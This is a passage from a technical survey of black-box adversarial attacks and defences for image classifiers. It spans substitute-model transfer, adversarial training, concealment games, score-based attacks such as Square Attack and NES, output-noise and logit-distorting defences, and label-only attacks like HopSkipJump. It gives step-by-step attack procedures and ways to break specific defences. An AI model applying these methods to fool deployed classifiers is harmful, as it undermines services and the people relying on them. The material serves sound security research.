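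Rejecting suspicious images may have made Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd harder to imitate. A rejected query gives the attacker no class label, and Mahmood and colleagues left rejected images out of the substitute's training. They say it is an open question whether an attacker could use those images.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both defences also gained at least 25 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who trained a substitute on the original labels and never queried the hidden model. But neither attacker built a substitute that copied the defence's design, with its own transformations in place of the secret ones. Carlini and Wagner took this approach when they trained their own autoencoders to defeat MagNet.

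Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because they wanted to know what each defence achieved by itself, so their result doesn't conflict with studies that found adversarial training effective against the same kind of attacker.

### Adversarially trained models

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Nine relied on transfer, two used only queries and two combined both. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, and an attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's label.

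All but two of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary model, and the best reached about 90%. No attack reached 17% against the adversarially trained model, and the transfer attacks succeeded just 1% to 3% of the time. With four times the budget, only three attacks passed 20% against standard adversarial training, and all three query the hidden model.

The substitutes in these tests were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes instead, the success rate against robust models rose by about 6.4 points on average. The table shows the results for Swin-L, the most robust model they tested. Ghost Networks relies on transfer alone, while BASES combines several substitutes and uses the hidden model's outputs to adjust their weights.

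| Attack on Swin-L | Ordinary substitutes | With robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, succeeded on 26.0% of images when run with full access to Swin-L, so the model has errors within the budget on at least that share. An attacker with ordinary substitutes found hardly any of these errors, but with better substitutes BASES found about half as many as AutoAttack did.

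Adversarial training removed most of the model's errors and made the remaining ones hard to find using an ordinary substitute model. The second protection is weaker now that anyone can download robust models from RobustBench, but the first does not depend on which substitutes attackers have.

Gradients help explain the difference. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of various models on 1,000 images. Robust models' gradients were closer to those of other robust models than to those of ordinary models, even when their architectures and sizes were very different. The researchers suggest that adversarial training removes the errors that ordinary models share, so an attacker needs a substitute that also lacks those errors to find the ones that remain.

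A defence that combined a robust model with an ordinary one came second on RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model made it vulnerable to perturbations built on ordinary substitutes. Good results against attackers with full access don't always carry over to black-box attacks, even when nothing suggests that the gradients are masked.

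### Whether to reveal that a model has a defence

Fenaux and colleagues found that an operator can gain by hiding whether its model is robust, because the best substitute depends on this. They used 181 models, 92 undefended and 89 defended, with 18 serving as substitutes and the rest as targets. The perturbation budgets were 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that the hidden models misclassified, averaged over nine transfer attacks.

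| Hidden models | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on a defended substitute raised the error rate by 8.1 points, 3.2 times the 2.5-point increase from attacks built on an undefended one. The substitute's defence didn't have to be the same kind as the target's. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended substitutes of varying robustness and found that how robust the substitute was made no consistent difference.

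Earlier tests of transfer attacks mostly used undefended substitute models, which made defended models look safer than they were. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose both the attack and the type of substitute, the attacker did 3.73 times as much damage to defended CIFAR-10 models as the best attack with an undefended substitute.

To measure how much secrecy itself helps the operator, they compared two games. In both, the operator chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended substitute. The attacker wants a high error rate and the operator wants a low one. In the Nash game, neither side knows the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the operator chooses first and the attacker sees the choice.

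The error rates for one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, show how the games work:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker will see whether the model is defended, the operator is better off defending it. The attacker then picks a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%, compared with 58.16% if the model were undefended.

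If the choice is secret, the operator can do slightly better by sometimes leaving the model undefended. Let p be the probability of doing so. The attacker has no reason to prefer either substitute when

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses. Secrecy has saved the operator 0.34 percentage points.

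The other attacks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, secrecy made a difference for five of the nine attacks, with an average benefit of 0.46 points for those five. On ImageNet, it made a difference for six, with an average benefit of 0.33 points. Over all nine attacks, the average benefit was about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet. An attacker would normally also choose the best of the nine attacks, and in that version of the game the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

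Both sides of the argument about concealment can use this study. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's defence status is beneficial, noting that revealing a single fact, without naming the defence, can already reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. Opponents of concealment can reply that the loss is less than one image in 200 for most of the attacks, and that the defence itself matters far more than whether anyone knows about it.

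The 3.2-fold difference compares an attacker who has the right kind of substitute with one who has the wrong kind. The fraction of a point applies to an attacker who works out what a sensible operator would do. In the VNI-FGSM game, the operator defends the model 78% of the time, so the attacker uses a defended substitute 95% of the time and seldom needs to be told whether the model is defended. Secrecy helps more against attackers who simply download an ordinary model, but the study doesn't report how many attackers do this.

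The operator doesn't have to hide the policy to get this small gain. With p at 0.215, the attacker can't push the error rate above 36.07% even after learning p. The operator could therefore publish p and conceal only the outcome of the draw, which is close to what supporters of a small secret key recommend. However, the operator would have to accept a 21.5% chance of running an undefended model, which would err on 58.16% of attacked images if the attacker learned it was undefended.

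The games also assume that someone attacks every image. Most services receive mainly ordinary images, on which undefended models make fewer mistakes. If attackers alter 11% of the images on ImageNet, an undefended model under the most damaging attack in the study makes about as many mistakes overall as a defended one. Below that share, an operator who counts all mistakes equally would do better without the defence. Attackers would then find it harder to guess which kind of model they faced, and secrecy could help the operator more than these games suggest.

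## Whether confidence scores can be returned safely

An attacker without a good substitute model can attack the hidden model directly, which is much easier if the service returns confidence scores. Operators often have good reasons to return them. A doctor using a medical classifier, for example, may want to act only on its confident answers.

### How scores reveal the gradient

The two-number classifier returns the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can query (3, 2), (3.1, 2) and (3, 2.1), which return 7, 7.3 and 7.4. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raised the score by 0.3, so the first number of the gradient is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The same calculation gives 4 for x₂. After three queries, the attacker knows the gradient, (3, 4), and can work out the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

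This method takes one query for each number in the input, plus one for the starting point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the attacker needs 150,529 queries. The gradient of a deep network changes with the input, so they would have to make that many queries at every step.

Attackers save queries by changing all the numbers at once, in random directions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes out the estimate. If f is the margin, x the image, u₁ to uₙ the random directions and μ a small step size, then

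ĝ = (1/(2μn)) × Σᵢ [ f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x − μuᵢ) ] × uᵢ.

Each difference measures how fast the margin changes along one direction, and multiplying by uᵢ turns that rate into a vector. For the two-number classifier with μ = 0.1, the scores along (1, 1) are 7.7 and 6.3, so the rate is 1.4/0.2 = 7 and the vector is (7, 7). Along (1, −1) the scores are 6.9 and 7.1, so the rate is −0.2/0.2 = −1 and the vector is (−1, 1). The two vectors average to (3, 4), the true gradient.

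Four queries are no improvement on three, but the method saves many queries on images, where the attacker uses far fewer directions than there are numbers in the image. With 60 random directions in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(60/150,528), or 0.02. That is a poor estimate, though its cosine is nearly eight times that of a typical random guess. Over successive estimates, the correct parts add up while the errors, which are unrelated, partly cancel.

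NES and SPSA, the method that Uesato and colleagues used to get past masked gradients, follow the same steps:

1. The attacker draws n random directions. NES draws each number in a direction from a normal distribution, while SPSA sets it to +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. The attacker queries the model on both sides of the image along each direction.
3. The attacker calculates ĝ and moves the image a short way against it. Some versions use only the signs of ĝ.
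4. If the image has left the perturbation budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted image.
5. The attacker repeats these steps until the label changes or the queries run out.

Uesato and colleagues believe that the choice among such methods matters little. They also point out that an exact gradient describes only an infinitely small region around the image, while a pair of queries measures the change over a finite distance. The queries can therefore reveal a slope that the exact gradient misses because of tiny flat or misleading patches.

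### Random search

An attacker can also use random search, which doesn't need a gradient estimate. The attacker proposes a change, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Square Attack, the best-known example, changes randomly placed square patches of the image and shrinks the patches as the search proceeds. NES uses dozens of queries before each step, whereas every query in a random search may improve the attack.

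In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran several score-based attacks on undefended classifiers with an L-infinity budget of about 13 brightness levels and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | How it searches | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Estimates the gradient afresh at each step | 99.5%, 347 queries | 99.3%, 1,406 queries |
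| Bandit | Reuses earlier estimates and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients | 100%, 213 queries | 99.6%, 428 queries |
| SignHunter | Looks only for the signs of the gradient | 100%, 213 queries | 100%, 314 queries |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches | 100%, 115 queries | 100%, 74 queries |

That budget was generous, and attacks need more queries when it is smaller. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, allowed only 4 levels on ImageNet. Square Attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 77.1% to 52.3% in 100 queries and to 9.3% in 2,500. NES did not reduce accuracy in 100 queries and left it at 64.9% after 2,500. Attacks also need more queries to produce a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, 100 queries reduced accuracy to 39.4% when any wrong label counted, but only to 75.6% when the label was chosen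 in advance.

### Fewer scores, rounded scores and noise

Operators can try to weaken these attacks by returning less information. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) tested a version of NES that uses only the confidence of the top class. With a limit of one million queries, it still made the classifier return the attacker's chosen wrong label for 93.6% of ImageNet images.

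Rounding the confidence scores didn't help in the same tests either. AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates gradients, succeeded on 99.89% of CIFAR-10 images with unrounded scores and with scores rounded to 8, 4 or 2 bits. The 2-bit result is surprising because 2 bits allow only four values, so a small change to an image would usually leave every rounded score the same. Coarse rounding should therefore be tested again before it is ruled out.

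Random noise is harder for the attacker to overcome. Suppose the operator of the two-number classifier adds fresh noise with standard deviation 1 to every score. The true scores at (3, 2) and (3.1, 2) differ by 0.3, but the difference between the two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The noisy difference therefore has the wrong sign 42% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

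An attacker who queries each point N times and averages the answers reduces the standard deviation of the difference to √(2/N). With 200 repeats per point, it falls to 0.1, a third of the true difference, and the sign is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The comparison then takes 400 queries instead of two. The number of repeats needed grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise would raise the total to 1,600 queries.

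The attacker can also take longer steps. Querying (4, 2) instead of (3.1, 2) makes the true difference 3, and two repeats per point then give the same relative accuracy. A long step doesn't distort the gradient estimate on a linear classifier, but it makes the estimate less accurate on a deep network.

Aithal and Li calculated how much noise an operator needs. On their ImageNet network, the steps of an NES attack changed the confidence of the attacker's target class by an average of 0.00000005. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is 200,000 times larger, yet it hardly affected the network's accuracy, because the top class usually leads by much more than 0.01. They estimated that such noise could raise the number of queries an attack needs to as many as 10¹⁵. In their experiments, NES succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images without noise, 20% with noise of 0.0001 and 2% with noise of 0.01.

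These attacks had to raise a class's confidence from near zero, where noise hides progress most. Attackers who accept any wrong label do much better. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a later defence by Aithal and Li that adds noise to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into confidences. Square Attack still succeeded on 66% of CIFAR-10 images and 88% of ImageNet images.

Averaging weakened the protection further. On CIFAR-10, averaging 25 answers at each step raised Square Attack's success against this defence from 57% to 87%. Against a defence that adds noise to the image before classification, it raised success from 57% to 97%.

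### Scores that point the wrong way

Averaging is useless against a defence that gives the same misleading answer every time. Chen and colleagues designed one called AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", which alters the logits after classification. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses their order within each interval. If L is the true margin and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, the linear version, AAA-linear, shows

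2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L.

With τ = 2, true margins of 7.0, 6.7 and 5.9 appear as 7.0, 7.3 and 4.1. On the two-number classifier, an attacker who moves from (3, 2) to (2.9, 2) lowers the true margin from 7.0 to 6.7, but sees it rise to 7.3 and rejects the move. An attacker who estimates the gradient from small steps around (3, 2) gets (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

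A larger move to (2.9, 1.8) lowers the true margin to 5.9, which is in the next interval, and the shown margin to 4.1, so the attacker accepts the move. Longer intervals make such jumps rarer, and Chen and colleagues used a length of 6 in logits. The ratio between two confidences is e raised to the difference between their logits, so at a margin of 6 the top class has about 400 times the confidence of the runner-up.

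AAA also adjusts the confidences to match, on average, how often the classifier is right. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. This is an average over groups of images, so an individual image can still have a misleading confidence.

After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, the network with AAA-linear was 80.6% accurate, compared with 0.1% for the undefended network, 49.2% for a network with random input noise and 67.4% for an adversarially trained one. AAA left accuracy on unaltered images at about 95%, while adversarial training reduced it to 87%.

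Anyone who suspects AAA-linear can search in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore offered a second version, AAA-sine, which adds a wave to the true margin. If c is the midpoint of the interval, it shows

L − ατ × sin(2π(L − c)/τ).

With α = 0.7, the shown margin moves in the opposite direction to the true margin over about 43% of each interval and in the same direction over the rest, so neither an ordinary search nor a reversed one can follow the shown margin all the way down. Accuracy was 76.4% against the reversed search, slightly below the 78.3% against ordinary Square Attack.

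### Changing direction when the search stalls

Those tests used attackers who kept to one rule and had only 100 queries. Two groups later attacked AAA by alternating between the rules. Fu and colleagues called their version the reverse tactic, and Dashtbani and colleagues called theirs the Pendulum attack.

Against AAA-linear with intervals of length 2, an attacker at a true margin of 7 starts by accepting steps that lower the shown margin. This drives the true margin up towards 8, where the shown margin is just above 6, and the search stalls. After a set number of failed attempts, the attacker switches to accepting higher shown margins. The shown margin then climbs back towards 8 while the true margin falls towards 6. When the search stalls again, the attacker returns to the original rule. A small step into the next interval, to a true margin of 5.9, now lowers the shown margin to 4.1.

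Fu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classifiers with 2,500 queries and a budget of about 13 levels. On RegNet-Y, changing direction reduced AAA-sine's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%, and AAA-linear's from 79.9% to 17.5%. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average successful attack took 2,946 queries, up from 115, so a test with 100 queries was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

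Chen and colleagues argue that real-world attackers don't know which defence they face, and would need extra queries and considerable effort to find out. That argument is weaker against this attack, which doesn't use AAA's formula. An attacker only has to notice that the search has stalled and try the other direction. Using this tactic by default weakens the attack only slightly on some models. It reduced the undefended RegNet-Y to 6.9% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for ordinary Square Attack. The difference was larger on MaxViT-T, the most robust classifier in the test, where the tactic left 39.1% accuracy and the ordinary attack left 15.1%.

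### Dashed Line Defense

Three defences from 2026 try to do better. Fu and colleagues argue that AAA failed because the shown margin changes smoothly over stretches long enough for an attacker to follow. Their Dashed Line Defense breaks each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two rules. If b is the start of the interval, r = L − b, and h is a constant between 0 and 1, it shows either

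the upper value, b + hτ + (1 − h)r, or the lower value, b + hτ − hr.

As the true margin falls, the shown margin falls on the upper line and rises on the lower line. The shown margins below are for τ = 2, h = 0.3 and 25 pairs of bands in each interval.

| True margin | AAA-linear shows | Dashed Line shows |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.30 (upper) |
| 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.39 (lower) |
| 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.95 (upper) |
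| 6.1 | 7.9 | 6.67 (upper) |
| 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.03 (lower) |

An attacker who moves from 7.0 to 6.7 sees the margin fall to 6.39 and accepts the move. Every further improvement in the same interval shows a higher value, whichever line it lands on, so the attacker rejects them all and can escape only by jumping below 6. An attacker who looks for higher values gets stuck on the upper line in the same way.

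Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the ordinary attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries, against a version of the defence that chooses between the lines at random. If the true margin starts at τ or more, no step changes it by more than ε, and the defence chooses the upper value with probability p, then the attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. If one step can change the margin by 2, the limit is 25%. Square Attack succeeded against 24% of the images on RegNet-Y, so the conditions for a very small limit evidently don't hold in practice.

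They tested Square Attack with four rules for accepting candidates: the ordinary rule, the reversing rule, a rule that accepts half of all worse candidates, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later. The table gives RegNet-Y's accuracy under attack, measured only on images it classified correctly beforehand.

| Rule | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line |
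|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Change direction after stalling | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Accept half of worse candidates | 32.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line's lowest accuracy, under simulated annealing, was 66.3%, well above AAA's lowest. The same attack produced its lowest accuracies on the other two classifiers, 60.9% and 81.4%. But simulated annealing is a weak attack, which left even the undefended RegNet-Y 61.5% accurate, so the test doesn't show how Dashed Line would fare against a strong attack designed for it.

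Such an attack seems easy to design, because an attacker who knows the formula can invert it, which none of the four rules does. Within an interval, every upper value is at least b + hτ, and every lower value is at most b + hτ, which is 6.6 in the example. A shown margin of 6.39 is below 6.6, so it comes from the lower line, which gives r = (6.6 − 6.39)/0.3 = 0.7 and a true margin of 6.7. A shown margin of 6.95 is above 6.6, which gives r = (6.95 − 6.6)/0.7 = 0.5 and a true margin of 6.5. The attacker needs to know only τ and h to recover the true margins, and can then run ordinary Square Attack on them.

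The operator could keep τ and h secret, but hiding only two numbers gives little protection. An attacker who changed an image in many small steps would see the returned margins lie along two sets of lines, and could probably estimate τ and h from their slopes and jumps.

Fu and colleagues rejected the random version for practical use because an attacker could resubmit an image until both values appeared and then follow the higher one. They say this takes five queries per image when the values are equally likely, but the average is three.

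The defence also distorts the scores for ordinary users. With the tested settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 5.9 appears as 0.03. With only two classes, the user would see a confidence of about 51% instead of the 99.7% the network calculated.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the label never changes. If the network gives cat a probability of 0.70 and dog 0.25, the ratio between them is 2.8. With m = 2 the user sees a ratio of 7.84, and with m = 0.5 a ratio of 1.67. An attacker who lowers the margin from 7.0 to 6.7 changes it by 4%, while a multiplier drawn from between 0.5 and 10 can vary twentyfold between queries.

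With multipliers from this range, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced it to 43% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. SignHunter's success rate on ImageNet fell from 100% to 24% with the narrower range and 21% with the wider one.

Dashtbani and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works but not the value of m. They tested one adaptive attack, which averages the answers to repeated queries. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded 43% to 55% of the time with 10 answers per step, depending on the range of multipliers, and 72% to 74% of the time with 100. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but expect the extra queries to be expensive and easier to detect.

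An attacker can do better than averaging against this design, because the same m multiplies every logit and cancels out of the ratio between two gaps. Suppose the three highest logits are 9, 2 and −1. The top one leads the second by 7 and the third by 10, a ratio of 0.7. If m is 3, the service returns 27, 6 and −3, and the leads become 21 and 30, but their ratio is still 0.7. The attacker can try to lower this ratio instead of the margin, without repeating any queries. Like the margin, the ratio reaches zero at the decision boundary. If the service returns confidences instead of logits, the attacker can compute the same ratio from their logarithms.

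The ratio is an imperfect guide because it also falls when the third logit drops. An attacker can't compute it when a service returns only two confidences. Large multipliers can also hide it by pushing the top confidence so close to 1 and the others so close to 0 that a computer rounds them off. A service whose confidences are usually rounded this way returns little more than a label. Dashtbani and colleagues didn't test an attack on the ratio, so their results provide little evidence about how the defence performs against an attacker who fully exploits knowledge of it.

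### Gradient Confusion

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the network's own gradients to decide which confidences to return. It is deterministic, so averaging reveals nothing new. For each image, the system takes three steps:

1. It calculates the true gradient of the margin, which it can do because it has the weights.
2. It searches for slightly altered confidences whose margin would have a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. The changes to all the confidences may add up to at most 0.5.
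3. If the search has changed the top class, the system raises the original one again.

To make the search manageable, the designers assume that the altered logits respond to changes in the image in the same way as the real logits. On ImageNet, the system changes the confidences of only 20 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling them all.

The designers also prove that a random search goes wrong more often when the angle θ between the true and shown gradients is larger. For very small steps in random directions, the attacker makes the wrong choice with a probability of at least θ/180°, or at least half the time at 90°. Above 90°, following the shown gradient raises the true margin.

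The measured angles were smaller than the design aims for. They ranged from about 25° to 84° on ten ImageNet images, with many near 50°, and averaged 25° to 28° during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images. At 50°, an attacker would choose wrongly in 28% of very small steps, and following the shown gradient would still make 64% as much progress as following the true one. At 27°, the figures are 15% and 89%. Angles like these would slow an attacker, but they don't obviously explain the size of the effect in the experiments.

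The experiments allowed 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. It also did well on ImageNet, although AAA-sine beat it against some attacks. The experiments then tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet model. One averaged ten answers per step, and the other changed direction after ten failed attempts. The table gives Square Attack's success rates.

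| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | ViT-B/16, averaging | ViT-B/16, changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 47.3% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion looks best on ViT-B/16 when each defence is judged by the more successful of the two adaptive attacks, but neither attack was designed for it. Averaging can only waste queries on a deterministic defence such as this, and changing direction was a response to AAA. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion 33.8% of the time on the same model, more often than either adaptive attack.

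An attacker can't undo this defence with arithmetic alone, as they can with Dashed Line, because the altered confidences depend on gradients that only the operator can calculate. That makes it the most promising of the three, but it adds about 15% to the time each answer takes and changes the confidences the most. The total change averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. A total of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence from some classes to others.

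### Attackers who ignore the scores

A defence that leaves every label unchanged does not affect label-only attacks, as Fu et al. say of Dashed Line. Chen et al. and Dashtbani et al. accept that their own defences have this limit, but reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens.

Noise that can change the label is an exception. Most ordinary images have large margins, so a little noise seldom changes their labels, but a label-only attack queries images close to the decision boundary, where the same noise often changes the label. When Aithal and Li added noise of 0.001 to the confidences before choosing the label, the success rate of one label-only attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% to 7%.

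If the labels stay the same, returning altered scores can never protect a classifier better than returning no scores, because an attacker can always ignore them. Altered scores therefore make sense only when customers need some measure of confidence, and an operator whose customers need only the label can leave the scores out. Scores that customers use have to stay accurate enough to be useful, and the attacker receives the same scores.

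## Whether returning only labels protects the model

If an operator returns no scores, an attacker without a good substitute model can still learn from the labels, which change only at the decision boundary.

### Measuring distances with labels

The two-number classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 labels (3, 2) as A. Suppose it returns only labels, and the attacker knows that lowering either number by 4 gives B. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each query, finds the distance to the boundary along x₁ to within 4/2⁹, or about 0.008, in nine queries. Nine more queries give the distance along x₂. The exact distances are 7/3 and 7/4.

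The boundary is closer along the number with the larger weight, so the attacker takes the inverses of the distances, 3/7 and 4/7, whose ratio of 3 to 4 gives the direction of the gradient. The shortest perturbation has length 1/√((3/7)² + (4/7)²) = 1.4, the same as an attacker who knew the weights would calculate. The attack took 18 queries, compared with three when the classifier returned scores.

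The same method would be slow on a photograph of 150,528 numbers, because nine queries for each number come to about 1.35 million. Changing one number also seldom changes the label. Practical label-only attacks therefore change the whole image at once.

### Boundary Attack

Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced, was the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers that needed no substitute model. It starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it:

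1. The attacker finds any image with a wrong label. In an untargeted attack, this can be random noise. In a targeted attack, it is an ordinary image from the chosen class.
2. The attacker takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and queries the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves slightly towards the original image and queries again.
4. The attacker keeps each move only if the label stays wrong, and returns to step 2 until moves towards the original image stop working.

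The attacker adjusts the step length. If the boundary is nearly flat over a random step, about half of the steps should leave the input with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the steps.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to the model, needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations. Many of the 1.2 million queries were used to shrink perturbations that were already hard to see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people would recognise as a cat but the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

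Boundary Attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks gradients. A one-step gradient attack failed completely on these networks, but Boundary Attack found perturbations only slightly larger than on undistilled networks for MNIST and about 1.5 times as large for CIFAR-10.

They then attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the top label each returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few perturbations were as small as those for the ImageNet networks, but most were 100 to 300 times as long, and some added slightly visible noise. They showed five altered images for each model but gave no success rate.

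### Searching for the nearest boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the attack into a problem that standard optimisation methods can solve. For an image x₀ with label y₀ and a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

This is the distance to the boundary in direction θ. For the two-number classifier at (3, 2), g is 7/3 in the direction (−1, 0), 7/4 in the direction (0, −1), and 7/5 in the best direction, (−3, −4). The label jumps from A to B, but the distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so an attacker can improve the direction little by little:

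1. The attacker finds a direction that leads to a wrong label and measures g(θ) by binary search.
2. The attacker draws a random vector u and measures g again in the slightly different direction θ + βu.
3. The attacker estimates the gradient of g as ĝ = u × (g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β. Cheng and colleagues average this over 20 random vectors.
4. The attacker replaces θ with θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size, and repeats from step 2.

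Suppose the attacker of the two-number classifier starts with θ = (−1, 0), where the distance is 2.33, and uses u = (0, −1) and β = 0.1. The distance at θ + βu = (−1, −0.1) is 2.07, so ĝ is about (0, 2.64). With η = 0.1, the updated direction is (−1, −0.264), where the distance is 1.79. One step has covered more than half the way from 2.33 to the minimum of 1.40.

The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbations and the average number of queries per image, for runs of different lengths on 100 images. Every attack succeeded on every image.

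| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, shorter run | 0.158, 123,879 queries | 5.98, 123,407 queries |
| Boundary Attack, longer run | 0.150, 220,144 queries | 3.77, 260,797 queries |
| Cheng and colleagues, shortest run | 0.205, 40,941 queries | 6.98, 71,100 queries |
| Cheng and colleagues, longest run | 0.145, 133,662 queries | 3.11, 237,342 queries |
| Carlini and Wagner, full access | 0.101 | 1.94 |

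Boundary Attack's inventors found it about as good as the Carlini and Wagner attack, which needs full access to the model. According to Cheng and colleagues, the inventors got this result because they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with one fixed setting. When that setting is tuned for each image, the attack produces clearly smaller perturbations than Boundary Attack.

The method also works on boosted decision trees, which have no gradient to use even when the attacker has the complete model. About 30,000 queries were enough to find small perturbations for trees trained on MNIST and on a particle-physics dataset.

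Binary searches use most of these queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduced the number of queries by checking only whether a new direction is better, not by how much. The attacker tests the new direction at the old distance, and if the label is wrong there, the boundary must be closer. In the example above, a single query at distance 2.33 along (−1, −0.1) returns B, so the new direction is better.

### HopSkipJump

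Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, returned to walking along the boundary but made better use of the answers. Boundary Attack discards a random step if the original label comes back. HopSkipJump uses that answer too, because it shows which side of the boundary the step landed on. Each round has three steps after the attacker has found a point x on the boundary:

1. The attacker draws B random directions u_b of length 1 and queries x + δu_b for each, where δ is small. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original one. The estimated direction into the wrong class is (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) × u_b.
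2. The attacker moves from x in that direction, with a shorter step if the first choice doesn't give a wrong label.
3. The attacker uses binary search between the new point and the original image to return to the boundary.

On the two-number classifier, an attacker who starts by lowering only x₁ reaches the boundary at (0.67, 2), which is 2.33 from (3, 2). From there, a small increase in either number gives A and a small decrease gives B, so these four queries give an estimated direction of (−1, −1). Its cosine with the best direction, (−3, −4), is 0.99. If the attacker moves 2.33 from the boundary point in the estimated direction and then searches back towards (3, 2), the new boundary point is 1.63 from (3, 2).

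Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the average estimate approaches the true gradient's direction as δ shrinks. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often and with smaller perturbations than both Boundary Attack and the method of Cheng and colleagues.

The number of queries also determines how long an attack takes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack would take 11 hours for one image, while 1,000 queries would take about half a minute.

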